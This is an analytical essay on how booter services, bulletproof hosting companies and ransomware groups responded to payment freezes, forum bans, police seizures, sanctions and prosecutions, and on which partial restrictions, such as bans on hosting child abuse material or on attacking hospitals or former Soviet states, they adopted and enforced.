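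Karami and colleagues worked with PayPal and the FBI. For about six weeks from April 2014 they recorded which PayPal accounts booters were using. They then reported the accounts to PayPal, which froze them while it investigated so that operators could not withdraw the money. Among 23 stable booters, the average life of an account fell from slightly over a week to about three and a half days, and the share of time PayPal was unavailable rose from 20 to 63 per cent. Seven of the booters closed. Several operators blamed the frozen money, and one wrote that he had been paying for servers out of his own pocket.

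Most of the other sites turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. Some disguised their dealings with PayPal or handled each payment by hand. These were poor substitutes. LizardStresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2 per cent of the people who registered ever paid, compared with 15 and 23 per cent at two booters that took PayPal. Media coverage may have drawn many curious visitors to LizardStresser, so the payment method probably explains only part of the gap. Later research on vDOS, a large booter, found that only 11 per cent of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although the site probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its owners.

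None of the operators in either study responded to PayPal by restricting what customers could attack. This would have been pointless, because PayPal objected to the whole business. AI sites under pressure from card companies can often keep their accounts by removing some kinds of content, but a booter could have satisfied PayPal only by closing.

Other companies took longer to act. All 15 booters whose attacks Karami and colleagues measured used Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, to protect themselves from rival booters. The researchers complained to Cloudflare in June 2014 and had received no answer when they published. By December 2022, Cloudflare was helping police suspend seized domains.

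One partial restriction in this market was both clear and lasting. On 28 October 2016 HackForums, a forum where booters advertised, removed its "Server Stress Testing" section and banned adverts for booters, while leaving the rest of the site open. In the preceding weeks, according to *Booting the Booters* by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, police had arrested the alleged owners of vDOS, someone had used HackForums to release the code behind a record-breaking attack on Krebs's website, and, a week before the ban, an even larger attack had disrupted Twitter, Netflix and other sites. The immediate cause of the ban was a telephone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent.

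The timing and scope of the ban make it look like a result of deterrence. It followed a police warning and covered the trade that had drawn their attention. It also lasted. In early 2023, members discussed a rumour that the section might return, and some remarked that everyone still thought booters were banned. The same forum carried the first adverts for WormGPT that year, so the ban had not led to a general objection to criminal services.

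Collier and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the number of attacks recorded by decoy computers with the number predicted from the existing trend and the time of year. Attacks fell by 30 per cent for 13 weeks, although no booter had lost its website. Operators had lost the place where they found customers. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018, and sellers moved to scattered channels on Discord and Telegram.

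The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) also tried to influence customers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses had grown throughout 2017, though more slowly than attacks on American ones. During the campaign, growth almost stopped in Britain while it accelerated in the United States.

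The comparison is persuasive because British and American customers use the same forums and speak the same language, but it covers only two countries. Collier and colleagues call the reduction clear and lasting, though their figures show British attacks jumping in August 2018. But Vu and colleagues, whose team includes everyone who worked on the earlier study, write that the effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped. Similar campaigns in other European countries have had mixed results.

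### The takedowns and their measured effects

Police have also acted against the booters themselves. On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators, shortly before the holidays, when attacks on gamers usually rise. Collier and colleagues found 32 per cent fewer attacks over the next ten weeks. Attacks fell by 49 per cent in the United States but did not change significantly in France, perhaps because France has its own large French-language market. Two of the three biggest booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market, so its owner probably gained from the operation.

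Police action can also provoke customers. When Dutch police led an operation against a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks in most countries fell for a few weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. The researchers think the increase was revenge.

Court cases had no consistent effect on attacks, which fell after a few widely reported sentences but not after others. This is consistent with the wider finding that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, although people considering a $20 subscription probably do not follow sentencing news.

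The largest operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. The NCA also set up fake booters that collected registrations and then displayed a warning. Vu and colleagues tracked the effects using visits to the seized domains, four separate records of attacks, and messages on HackForums and Telegram.

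Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned, and the other 25 were back after a median of 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours. The sites that reopened after the December seizures received 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the originals. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the December seizures, but for at most about six weeks. The May seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

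Even the December figure may be too high. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four records also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat the drop as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. Oddly, attacks recovered even though the reopened sites had lost most of their visitors. New booters may have replaced the old ones, or customers may have found other methods. The two largest booters, responsible for over half the attacks that booters themselves reported, survived both rounds of seizures.

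| Pressure | Date | Measured effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal freezes booters' accounts | June–July 2014 | PayPal unavailable 63% of the time, up from 20%; 7 of 23 booters closed | Unknown; measurement ended after about seven weeks |
| HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | Attacks down 30% | 13 weeks |
| NCA buys search adverts | December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth in attacks on the UK stopped | Until about August 2018 |
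| FBI seizes 15 domains | December 2018 | Attacks down 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 domains | December 2022 | Attacks down 20–40% | At most about six weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains | May 2023 | No clear change | None |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the PayPal study counted booters rather than attacks, and the later studies used different records and models. Still, the 2022 seizures needed far more police work than a telephone call to a forum owner, and attacks recovered sooner after the seizures. Separating operators from their customers may do as much as seizing their websites, with less effort.

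### Leaving, reopening and changing the rules

A seizure takes away a booter's domain, but a new one is cheap, so operators who were not arrested could choose whether to continue. Those who quit after the December 2022 seizures are the best evidence of deterrence in this market. One wrote on Telegram the day after the seizures that the business was illegal, risky and unsustainable. Two openly gave up, offering their domains and code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest left quietly.

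Some of the 23 departures may have had causes other than fear. Police had arrested seven alleged operators in the United States and Britain, which could account for several. Some booters had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the seizures, which suggests operators regularly leave for ordinary reasons such as boredom or poor sales.

The operators who reopened gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption, announced new addresses on Telegram, and relied less on American companies. Of the domains seized in December 2022, 88 per cent had been registered in the United States, compared with 69 per cent of those seized in May 2023. The operators were avoiding risk without selling any less, much as Jacobs's drug dealers did when they changed how they sold.

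Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already been seized in December. Their owners had come back after losing a website once, and all of them came back again. The December seizures had removed the operators who were easiest to deter, so a second round of the same strength could be expected to achieve less. Vu and colleagues suggest that it may take many more rounds to wear down those who remain.

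Vu and colleagues do not describe any operator who responded by changing the rules on what customers could attack, though they were not studying terms of service and could have missed some changes. But operators had little reason to make any. Prosecutors treated the entire service as a crime, so an operator who banned attacks on schools would have faced much the same charges as before. Partial restrictions are only worth adopting under pressure if somebody with power over the business will accept them, and neither PayPal nor the FBI was offering to do so.

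Customers' beliefs about the law did change. In earlier research, many had thought that booting was legal or that the police ignored it. Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts on HackForums from the months around the seizures and no longer found significant evidence of that belief. More members were afraid of arrest, though few posts expressed this. Part of the change may be because the forum's members had drifted towards fraud and were no longer a major source of customers for booters. If the belief has faded more widely, new operators will find it harder to convince themselves of what Dobbs believed.

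### Police action in 2025 and 2026

Police have continued to seize booters and have put more effort into warning customers. In 2025, Polish police arrested four people who allegedly ran six sites with prices starting at €10. In the week of 13 April 2026, 21 countries jointly arrested four suspects, seized 53 domains and obtained databases with more than 3 million user accounts, according to SecHub's *Operation PowerOFF*, which quotes the European police agency Europol. They also sent warnings to more than 75,000 users. Seized sites now display a notice that includes the sentence "DDoS attacks are illegal" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

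On 15 September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had more than 550,000 users and had lost another domain in the 2022 operation. The site advertised itself as the "longest-running" platform of its kind. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports hundreds of attacks since 2022, while *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands, which is much more plausible for a site of that size. The department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested. Over eight years it has charged 12 people and seized more than 100 domains, so an operator is far more likely to lose a domain than to be charged.

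Attacks are becoming fewer but stronger. Woollacott (2026), in *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'*, credits police with part of the fall in numbers and attributes the greater intensity to hijacked cloud servers and very large botnets, which are networks of infected devices controlled by one person. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of four botnets that had taken over more than three million routers, cameras and similar devices. Collier and colleagues had already noticed customers moving towards botnets in 2019, after the first big takedown.

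## Hosting companies that ignore complaints, and what they still refuse

Bulletproof hosting companies rent servers to people who run booters, phishing pages and botnets. Their selling point is tolerance, which makes them a close, older equivalent of an AI service that does not look at what its users do. Yet several have published short lists of things they refuse to host.

### How a bulletproof host works

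Every server on the internet has an IP address, a number that identifies it and the network it belongs to. Someone who finds a phishing page can look up which company holds the address and send it a complaint. A normal host warns the customer or shuts off the server, while a bulletproof host ignores the complaint, sends a false reply, or moves the customer to a new address. But every host buys its connection from a larger network, an intermediary called its upstream provider, which can disconnect the host.

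Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks and were easy to spot because so much abuse came from one place. In *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, an article for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, Arnold (2025) explains that most now divide the business among several companies. One may own the building, another the servers and a third the IP addresses, while a shell company deals with customers. Staff at each company can refer complainants to one of the others. If a supplier of IP addresses withdraws, the host rents new addresses elsewhere.

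Like the seller of an uncensored chatbot, a bulletproof host skips a check that its competitors perform. But outsiders can see a phishing page and complain about it, while chatbot conversations are usually private. Hosts therefore learn about some of their customers' crimes even if they don't want to.

### MaxiDed and the price of tolerance

The most detailed evidence about hosting companies that ignore complaints comes from MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018, arrested two men and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analyses seven years of records from the company's databases. Police had tapped one server for over two years, and the intercepted data matched the seized data, so the operators probably had not falsified their records.

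MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside resellers offered servers from lawful hosting companies, and it kept 20 per cent of each sale. It had no network of its own, but customers saw only its name. Of the 56,113 server packages on offer over the seven years, 14,931 openly allowed some kind of abuse. Resellers ticked the kinds they would accept from a list of 12. The researchers grouped the packages by the riskiest use each one allowed. Packages that allowed a risky use usually allowed the milder ones too.

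| Riskiest use allowed | Packages on sale, May 2018 | Median monthly price | Median rental period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 1,036 | $50 | 91 days |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | 404 | $67 | 92 days |
| Anonymised connections, dedicated file-sharing servers | 630 | $55 | 90 days |
| Spam software, gambling, counterfeit medicines, ignoring copyright complaints | 1,279 | $108 | 61 days |
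| Scanning the whole internet | 254 | $164 | 46 days |
| Faking the sender's address, typically for denial-of-service attacks | 354 | $174 | 31 days |

Each box a reseller left unticked was a partial restriction. Noroozian and colleagues suspect that resellers chose which boxes to tick based partly on what their upstream providers would tolerate. If so, these restrictions are an example of deterrence by intermediaries, and an unusually precise one, because resellers set them separately for each package.

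MaxiDed's staff treated the limits as a matter of price. They disapproved of customers who abused ordinary servers only because those customers should have bought a more expensive package. In one exchange, staff offered to restore a server suspended over complaints if the customer paid a $300 "abuse fee". The simple model of an operator's choice leaves out this option of allowing a risky use and charging more for it. MaxiDed also passed much of the risk to customers, who paid in advance and got no refund if an upstream provider shut off their server. Customers responded by renting for shorter periods when they planned something riskier.

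The public list was also incomplete. Before the police operation, one of the researchers posed as a customer and asked for servers to host malware, spam and botnet controllers. MaxiDed replied, "We don't mention what you want on the public list", and sent links to suitable servers. The website therefore made MaxiDed look more selective than it was.

Some packages explicitly banned certain content. One advertised package, for a server in Saudi Arabia, allowed adult content and spam software but banned child sexual abuse material, bestiality and anti-government sites. The ban on anti-government sites was presumably due to the server's location. Moral objection is an unlikely reason for the ban on child abuse material, because the owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for such material. The reseller or the upstream provider may have insisted on that ban.

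### Thin profits and where to intervene

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the seven years and made a profit of about $280,000 before paying for staff, offices and equipment. DepFile made nearly $4.4 million and left about $400,000 in bills to MaxiDed unpaid. The researchers speculate that the owners valued the hosting company mainly as a source of cheap servers for DepFile.

"Platforms in Everything", a study of the hosting company MaxiDed, looked for points where outside pressure could have stopped the business. Pressure on upstream providers seemed unlikely to work because the resellers had used 394 of them. Although 15 hosted half the abuse-tolerant servers sold, hundreds of others could have replaced those 15. Two resellers supplied 89 per cent of the abuse-tolerant packages, but outsiders could not identify them. Payment companies had some influence at first. PayPal became much harder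 to use in 2015, and MaxiDed turned increasingly to cryptocurrency.

Noroozian and colleagues concluded that the platform's thin profit made it vulnerable, since even a small rise in costs might make the business unsustainable. They suggested that a believable threat of prosecution could raise costs even without a prosecution, because operators would have to hide more carefully. The other option was to close the platform, which is difficult to repeat.

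Higher costs would be more likely to close a host like MaxiDed than to make it selective, because a company earning so little could hardly have afforded staff to check what its customers were doing.

### CyberBunker's two exceptions

CyberBunker had a simpler rule, promising on its website to host any content except child pornography and terrorism, and to keep customers online "no matter what". Its Dutch founder ran a data centre in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands from about 2000. After a fire there led to the discovery of an ecstasy laboratory, he moved the business to another old bunker, in the German town of Traben-Trarbach, where it operated from 2013 until police raided it in September 2019.

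Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2023) set out the facts in its ruling. Customers did not have to give their names, and over 90 per cent of payments arrived in bitcoin. Staff could have inspected the servers, but there was no evidence that they ever did. Customers used the servers for phishing, copyright infringement, drug markets and, despite the ban, distributing sexual images of children and adolescents. One drug market paid up to €3,735 a month in rent, while its operators earned at least €100,000 a month in commission. Its users made 239,617 illegal drug sales, worth about €41 million.

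The trial court had calculated that 83.86 per cent of customers used their servers for crime. The BGH rejected this figure because it came from a single-day count of servers rather than customers. It still accepted that criminal activity took up the great majority of the rented space.

CyberBunker's staff left about 80 per cent of abuse complaints unread. They usually ignored the rest, or replied untruthfully that the abuse would stop. They then forwarded the customer a request to stop, along with a promise to try to keep the server online whatever was on it. They shut off a server after repeated complaints in only a few cases, and only because the upstream provider might otherwise have blocked their addresses or the whole bunker's connection.

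In December 2016 CyberBunker's founder learned from a complaint that a customer was running a botnet, and he cut off the servers at once, although the company's website did not list botnets among the things it refused to host. In practice, CyberBunker dropped customers who endangered its connection. This fits deterrence by an intermediary much better than a moral objection to child abuse, because acting on that objection would have required somebody to look for abuse material.

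### What the courts made of the operators' ignorance

In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation. The founder received five years and nine months in prison, and the lightest sentence was one year, suspended. But the court acquitted all eight of aiding specific crimes by customers. Safferling (2023), in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz im Cyberbunker Fall*, explains that the defendants knew their servers were mainly used for crime, but learned of specific offences only afterwards.

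Prosecutors appealed against the acquittals, which the BGH upheld in September 2023. An accomplice need not know every detail of a crime but must have its essential features in mind, so being willing to assist with any crime at all is not enough.

The convictions also stood. The group's business plan included hosting customers even after learning of their specific crimes, and staff had often done so. Hosting a customer with that knowledge counts as aiding the crime, so the organisation existed to commit crimes even though prosecutors could not tie its members to the offences they had charged. The defendants could not rely on the legal protection for hosts that unknowingly store other people's data, partly because they hid customers from the police.

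German law also required the group to have a shared aim beyond making money. The BGH found one partly in the members' belief in an internet free from state control. Such a belief can serve as an appeal to a higher loyalty, one of Sykes and Matza's excuses, but here it helped to convict the group.

The two exceptions did little for the defence. The acquittals depended on what the operators did not know, and would probably have been the same if CyberBunker had refused nothing. The exceptions may even have hurt the defence, because the trial court used the website as evidence of the business model, and a list of two exceptions implies that all other content is acceptable. The promise to keep customers online "no matter what" was probably more damaging.

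The court applied a heavier sentencing range, from six months to ten years, because the group mainly supported serious drug offences. The group might have avoided that range if it had added drug markets to the list of what it refused and enforced the list. German law therefore offered some marginal deterrence, but the operators would have had to give up some of their main customers to benefit from it.

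The acquittals give hosts an incentive not to look for crimes on their servers. A host has to inspect servers or read complaints to enforce a ban, and if it discovers other crimes and does nothing, it can be convicted of aiding them. Not looking costs less and can be legally safer. The same reasoning could discourage an AI company from reviewing its users' conversations. German legislators partly addressed the problem in October 2021 by making it a crime to run an online marketplace for illegal goods, even if the operator does not know what is being traded. The law came too late to apply to CyberBunker.

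Prosecutors opened 227 further cases against customers but had to drop most of them because they could not identify the suspects, according to *Darknet operators of cyber bunker convicted and sentenced in Germany*.

### Which bans recur

Virtualine, another bulletproof host, had the same two exceptions as CyberBunker. It advertised hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities" and boasted on HackForums in 2025 that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", but it claimed to refuse customers involved in terrorism or child sexual abuse material. US prosecutors allege that it did not enforce either ban. Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that Virtualine allegedly provided an IP address to a forum that sold sexual images of minors. About a month later, in January 2026, it received complaints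 from authorities in three countries, an American child protection organisation and a victim's lawyer.

Kapko's *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (2026) reports that Virtualine, a large host, received almost a fifth of the illicit money that researchers had tracked in 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of Virtualine's web address in October (*“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026).

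All three published lists of what hosts refuse, from CyberBunker, Virtualine and MaxiDed's Saudi server, include child sexual abuse material, and two include terrorism. Both are crimes that police in most countries pursue, so a host that accepted them openly would have few safe places to operate. Three lists are a small sample, though, and many hosts advertise only on underground forums.

None of the three lists bans attacks on the host's own country, although Russian-speaking ransomware groups commonly have such a rule. The closest rule is the Saudi server's ban on anti-government sites. Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg, suggests why a host might want a rule like this. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza served ransomware groups and sellers of password-stealing malware,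 whose victims included American defence and technology companies. Russian police arrested two of its owners over Blacksprut, a Russian drug market that Aeza also hosted. A Russian host that wanted to avoid arrest would have more reason to refuse Blacksprut than to refuse people attacking Americans.

### Sanctions and rebranding

Western police can rarely arrest anyone in Russia, so in 2025 governments turned to sanctions, which freeze a company's assets in their jurisdictions and forbid dealings with it. In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, which had supplied infrastructure to the ransomware group LockBit (CyberScoop, *U.S. sanctions bulletproof hosting provider for supplying LockBit infrastructure*). Britain also sanctioned XHOST, a company set up to support and disguise Zservers' activity, according to a Government of Jersey notice (2025).

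The United States sanctioned Aeza in July. By November Aeza had rebranded, built new infrastructure with no visible connection to the old, and begun using a British company, Hypercore, to evade the sanctions. It also had front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* describes the second round of sanctions, which covered these companies and another St Petersburg host, Media Land. Media Land's director, Aleksandr Volosovik, known online as Yalishanda, had been in the business for almost a decade, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*.

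There are no reports that Zservers, Aeza or Media Land responded by restricting what customers could do. Governments and security companies have more reason to publicise evasion than improvement, so a quiet change could have gone unnoticed. Still, the sanctions gave the hosts little reason to adopt a partial restriction, and booter operators had been in much the same position with PayPal. The sanctions apply to the whole company, so a host that dropped ransomware groups but kept drug markets would have no obvious claim to relief. The US Treasury says it aims to change behaviour and that companies can apply for removal, but its announcement about Aeza sets no specific conditions.

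In August 2026, the security company Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* described a more fragmented market in which newcomers had replaced the old leaders, while demand remained. Prosecutors have continued to act. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports that a grand jury in Ohio indicted three Russians and their hosting services over attacks on banks, hospitals and other targets that caused more than $62 million in losses. None of the published lists bans attacks on hospitals or banks.

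### Refusing the worst to protect the rest

A host may refuse the worst content so that it can keep hosting everything else for money. Police and upstream providers act fastest on child abuse and terrorism, so a host that refuses both can expect less attention. A partial restriction would then help a criminal business last longer, and regulators who pressed only for bans on the worst content might make the rest of the business harder to shut down.

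The best evidence for this comes from a long-running Dutch host that Arnold describes without naming. After a raid in 2020, it largely removed malware, phishing and botnet controllers from its network. Since then it appears to have limited abusive customers to pirated material and similar content, which security researchers scrutinise less. The host was still operating in late 2025. Both the timing and the choice of what to remove fit deterrence. Unlike the bans at CyberBunker and Virtualine, this change was visible in the network itself, although Arnold's account is an outsider's assessment.

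The Dutch host also had more to lose than most, because it owned its data centre, which it could not easily move, and had used the same companies and addresses for years. Hosts that rent everything can abandon a company and open another, as Aeza did, so they have less reason to give up customers. This may explain why hosts of the older kind, according to Arnold, often try to avoid attention after police action.

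CyberBunker and Virtualine do not disprove the objection, because neither seems to have enforced its ban. Court cases are also biased evidence, because a host that enforced a narrow ban and avoided notice would not appear in them.

Even if the Dutch host's restrictions protected its business, the public may have gained, since pirated films do less harm than botnets. But the gain depends on where the rejected customers went. Only about a fifth of MaxiDed's abuse-tolerant packages ever sold, so a customer turned away by one host could probably have found another quickly.

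## Ransomware groups' lists of forbidden victims

LockBit, which used servers from the sanctioned host Zservers, also had rules about whom its partners could attack, as do many other ransomware groups. Leaks and police operations have exposed some of these groups' internal records, so researchers can sometimes check what happened to people who broke the rules.

### Who writes the rules

In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group writes the software that encrypts victims' files, runs the website where victims negotiate, and sets the rules. Its affiliates break into organisations, steal data, lock the files and demand a ransom, which they share with the core group. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) reviews 551 sources on three of the largest groups, LockBit, Conti and ALPHV (also called BlackCat). LockBit's affiliates collected the ransom themselves and passed on 20 per cent,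 ALPHV paid its affiliates up to 90 per cent, and Conti paid a fixed wage.

When an affiliate breaks the rules, the core group can expel them by closing the account they use to run attacks. It can also give the victim a free key to decrypt its files. According to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight*, RansomHub promised a free key to any off-limits organisation that an affiliate attacked by mistake. Both measures come only after the victim's systems have stopped working.

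The core group and its affiliates have different interests in the rules. Suppose a hospital would pay $1 million. At LockBit's rates, the affiliate would keep $800,000 and the core group would get $200,000. If the core group expects to earn another $10 million under its current name, and thinks the attack adds a 3 per cent chance of a police shutdown, its expected loss is $300,000, so it does better to forbid the attack. The affiliate has much less to lose from a shutdown. In SC Media's *Ransomware groups don’t abide by promises not to target healthcare*, Bernhard Schneider of the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that tracks cyberattacks, points out that affiliates can move to another group. A core group may therefore sincerely want a rule that its affiliates have good reason to break.

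### What the lists forbid

Nearly all the published lists protect former Soviet states, but they differ about everything else.

| Group | Countries off limits | Healthcare | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Manual | Former Soviet states | Hospitals and vaccine companies off limits | Morgues off limits |
| RansomHub | Former Soviet states, Cuba, North Korea, China | No rule reported | Charities and victims who have already paid off limits |
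| Anubis | Former Soviet states and the BRICS countries, such as Brazil and India | No rule | Schools, governments and charities off limits |
| KillSec | 14 former Soviet states | No encryption where it could kill patients; data theft allowed | No encryption of power plants or oil and gas sites; charities and private schools allowed |
| LockBit 5.0 | Former Soviet states | Any medical facility allowed | Critical infrastructure allowed |

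RansomLook's *killsec3 — RaaS Rules* reproduces KillSec's terms, which are unusually detailed. Affiliates may not encrypt files at cardiology centres, neurosurgery departments or maternity hospitals, but may steal data from them. They may attack private, profitable dental clinics and plastic surgeons with "extreme caution". KillSec therefore gives up the attacks most likely to cause a death and make headlines, while keeping as much of the income as it can. Fear of the police does not explain every clause, though, because KillSec also encourages attacks on police stations.

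Anubis leaves healthcare off its list of protected sectors, and its conduct matches that omission. Bell's *Ransomware in Healthcare* (2026) found that healthcare made up at least 20 per cent of the victims Anubis listed in 2025, and that the group had published clinical photographs of a gynaecology practice's patients. Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* suggests that medical organisations may appeal to Anubis because they hold sensitive data and face strict privacy rules.

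The Read the Manual gang's list is the clearest example of one adopted out of caution. According to The CyberWire's *A look into the Read the Manual ransomware-as-a-service gang*, researchers at the security company Trellix concluded that the gang avoided certain victims to keep a low profile.

### Colonial Pipeline and the forum bans

In May 2021 an attack by the group DarkSide led to the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million. DarkSide then promised to check every company its partners wanted to encrypt, to avoid "social consequences". It wrote, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2021).

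DarkSide closed within days of making this promise, too soon to test it, and blamed the seizure of its servers. Phipps and Nurse mention the closure as a possible exit scam, in which a core group disappears with its affiliates' money. DarkSide soon returned as BlackMatter, which had a policy against attacking healthcare. Its affiliates attacked healthcare anyway, according to the CyberPeace Institute. The same operation later became ALPHV, which withdrew most of its rules after police acted against it.

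REvil, a group with close ties to DarkSide, also announced new limits in the week of the closure. Krebs on Security reported that affiliates could no longer attack healthcare, education or government bodies in any country, and needed approval before infecting anyone. Prior approval is a stronger control than expulsion because it can prevent the damage. But the core group would then know about each crime in advance. That knowledge is a serious legal risk for a hosting company, as the CyberBunker case showed, but a smaller one for a ransomware group that already takes a share of every ransom.

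Two of the main Russian-language crime forums also reacted. XSS banned ransomware affiliate programmes, rentals and sales, and its administrator complained of "too much PR", according to *Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads*. Dissent (2021) reported in *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* that Exploit did the same within a day because ransomware attracted "a lot of attention". A similar announcement on RaidForums, an English-language forum, turned out to be a joke.

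The timing and scope of these bans suggest deterrence, as with HackForums' 2016 ban on booter adverts. The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* notes that forum administrators have often banned a topic when they thought police might target them. Neither XSS nor Exploit objected to crime in general, and Exploit carried adverts for WormGPT two years later.

ReliaQuest's *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban* reports that XSS and Exploit deleted the ransomware groups' recruitment threads, but describes the ban as "sort of" working. Recruitment continued elsewhere. ALPHV promoted itself on underground forums after its launch in November 2021, and DragonForce and Anubis have advertised on such forums since.

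### Promises to spare hospitals

Many ransomware groups said during the Covid-19 pandemic that they would not attack healthcare organisations. The CyberPeace Institute's *Big Statements Matter Little for Victims* (2021) identified at least 39 groups that had done so in the previous 18 months. Of these, 12 had promised not to, and at least six of the 12 had attacked hospitals.

Some of the 12 may not have thought they were breaking a promise. They had promised to spare "hospitals", or vague categories such as "medical organisations", and most of them considered drug companies acceptable targets because these supposedly profited from the pandemic. The figures also don't give a rate of compliance, because the institute looked for groups that had broken their promises, so the 12 exclude any that kept them.

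Three groups said publicly that they might attack hospitals by mistake and would then supply a free decryption key. The 2020 attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital shows how little a key can help. DoppelPaymer, the group responsible, provided one soon after learning what it had attacked, but the hospital could not retrieve data from its systems for weeks. A 78-year-old woman died after an ambulance had to take her to a hospital 32 kilometres away. It is uncertain whether the delay caused her death.

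LockBit's best-known apology was for an affiliate's attack on the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto on 18 December 2022. ITPro's *LockBit issues rare apology for Toronto SickKids ransomware attack* dates the apology to 30 December. LockBit gave the hospital a free decryption key and said that it had blocked the affiliate for breaking its rules. By then the hospital had restored half of its priority systems, according to *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor* (2022).

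LockBit had not removed the affiliate. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the affiliate built 127 more attacks, negotiated with 50 victims, collected several ransoms and remained active until British police and their partners took control of the group's systems in February 2024. LockBit's affiliates had targeted more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies since June 2022. LockBit could apologize at almost no cost, but expelling a productive affiliate would have lost it a fifth of that affiliate's ransoms.

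Some of the concern was real. In leaked private messages, Conti's members complained that a colleague's attack on a hospital had damaged the group's reputation. But Conti also attacked Ireland's national health service, so these worries did not amount to an effective rule.

### Healthcare attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on healthcare have since increased. Bell counted 1,592 healthcare victims listed between 2023 and 2025 on 135 leak sites, the websites where ransomware groups name victims and publish stolen data. The annual number rose by 86 per cent over the period. Listings of hospitals fell by 9 per cent in 2024 and rose by 74 per cent in 2025. These figures do not show whether healthcare's share of all attacks grew, because attacks on other sectors may have grown as quickly. They also leave out attacks that never appeared on a leak site.

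*Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) covers 27,629 posts from 325 groups, most of them from the past few years. Healthcare accounted for 10.9 per cent of the posts where the victim's sector could be identified, behind only industrial and IT companies. Education took a larger share of attacks than its economic weight would predict, even though several groups forbid attacks on schools. Part of that excess may come from the method, which often identified sectors by keywords in victims' names and so could recognise schools easily.

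Some groups no longer claim to spare hospitals. LockBit's 3.0 rules limited which medical institutions affiliates could attack, but version 5.0, released in the second half of 2025, lets them attack any. Another group, Qilin, declared in 2024 that it would attack medical institutions. Qilin and a rival, INC Ransom, accounted for about a quarter of the healthcare victims that Bell counted. Bell suggests that looser rules may have contributed to the rise at the end of 2025.

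Akira, by contrast, may be quietly enforcing a rule against attacking healthcare providers, which attracts less notice than breaking such a rule and apologising. Akira is one of the busiest groups, but it listed only 22 healthcare victims in 2025, and about 82 per cent of those did not treat patients directly. Bell thinks this could be deliberate avoidance, though Akira's way of finding victims might also explain it. If it is deliberate, Akira resembles the Dutch hosting company that dropped its most dangerous customers after a raid and went on trading.

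### The rule on former Soviet states

Ransomware groups follow the rule protecting former Soviet states much more closely than the rule protecting hospitals. IntelFusions' *Extortion crew hits Russian firms and flags who paid* (2026) counted 7,576 victims on leak sites in the year to September 2026. Only about 23 of them (0.3 per cent) were Russian, although Russia produces roughly 2 per cent of the world's economic output. One small group, Audit Team, had listed ten Russian organisations since April. It was the only one of the 83 groups with at least ten victims that listed Russia more often than any other country.

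Müller and Yannikos also found far fewer Russian victims than the size of Russia's economy would predict. The shortfall was even larger for China and Japan. No list in the table protects Japan, so something other than a rule, perhaps language, must keep some countries' numbers low. Groups may also avoid publishing the names of Russian victims they attacked by mistake. But LockBit's ransomware provides evidence for the rule, because it checked whether a computer was in a former Soviet state before running. A program can recognise a country much more easily than a hospital, so this rule is also easier to enforce.

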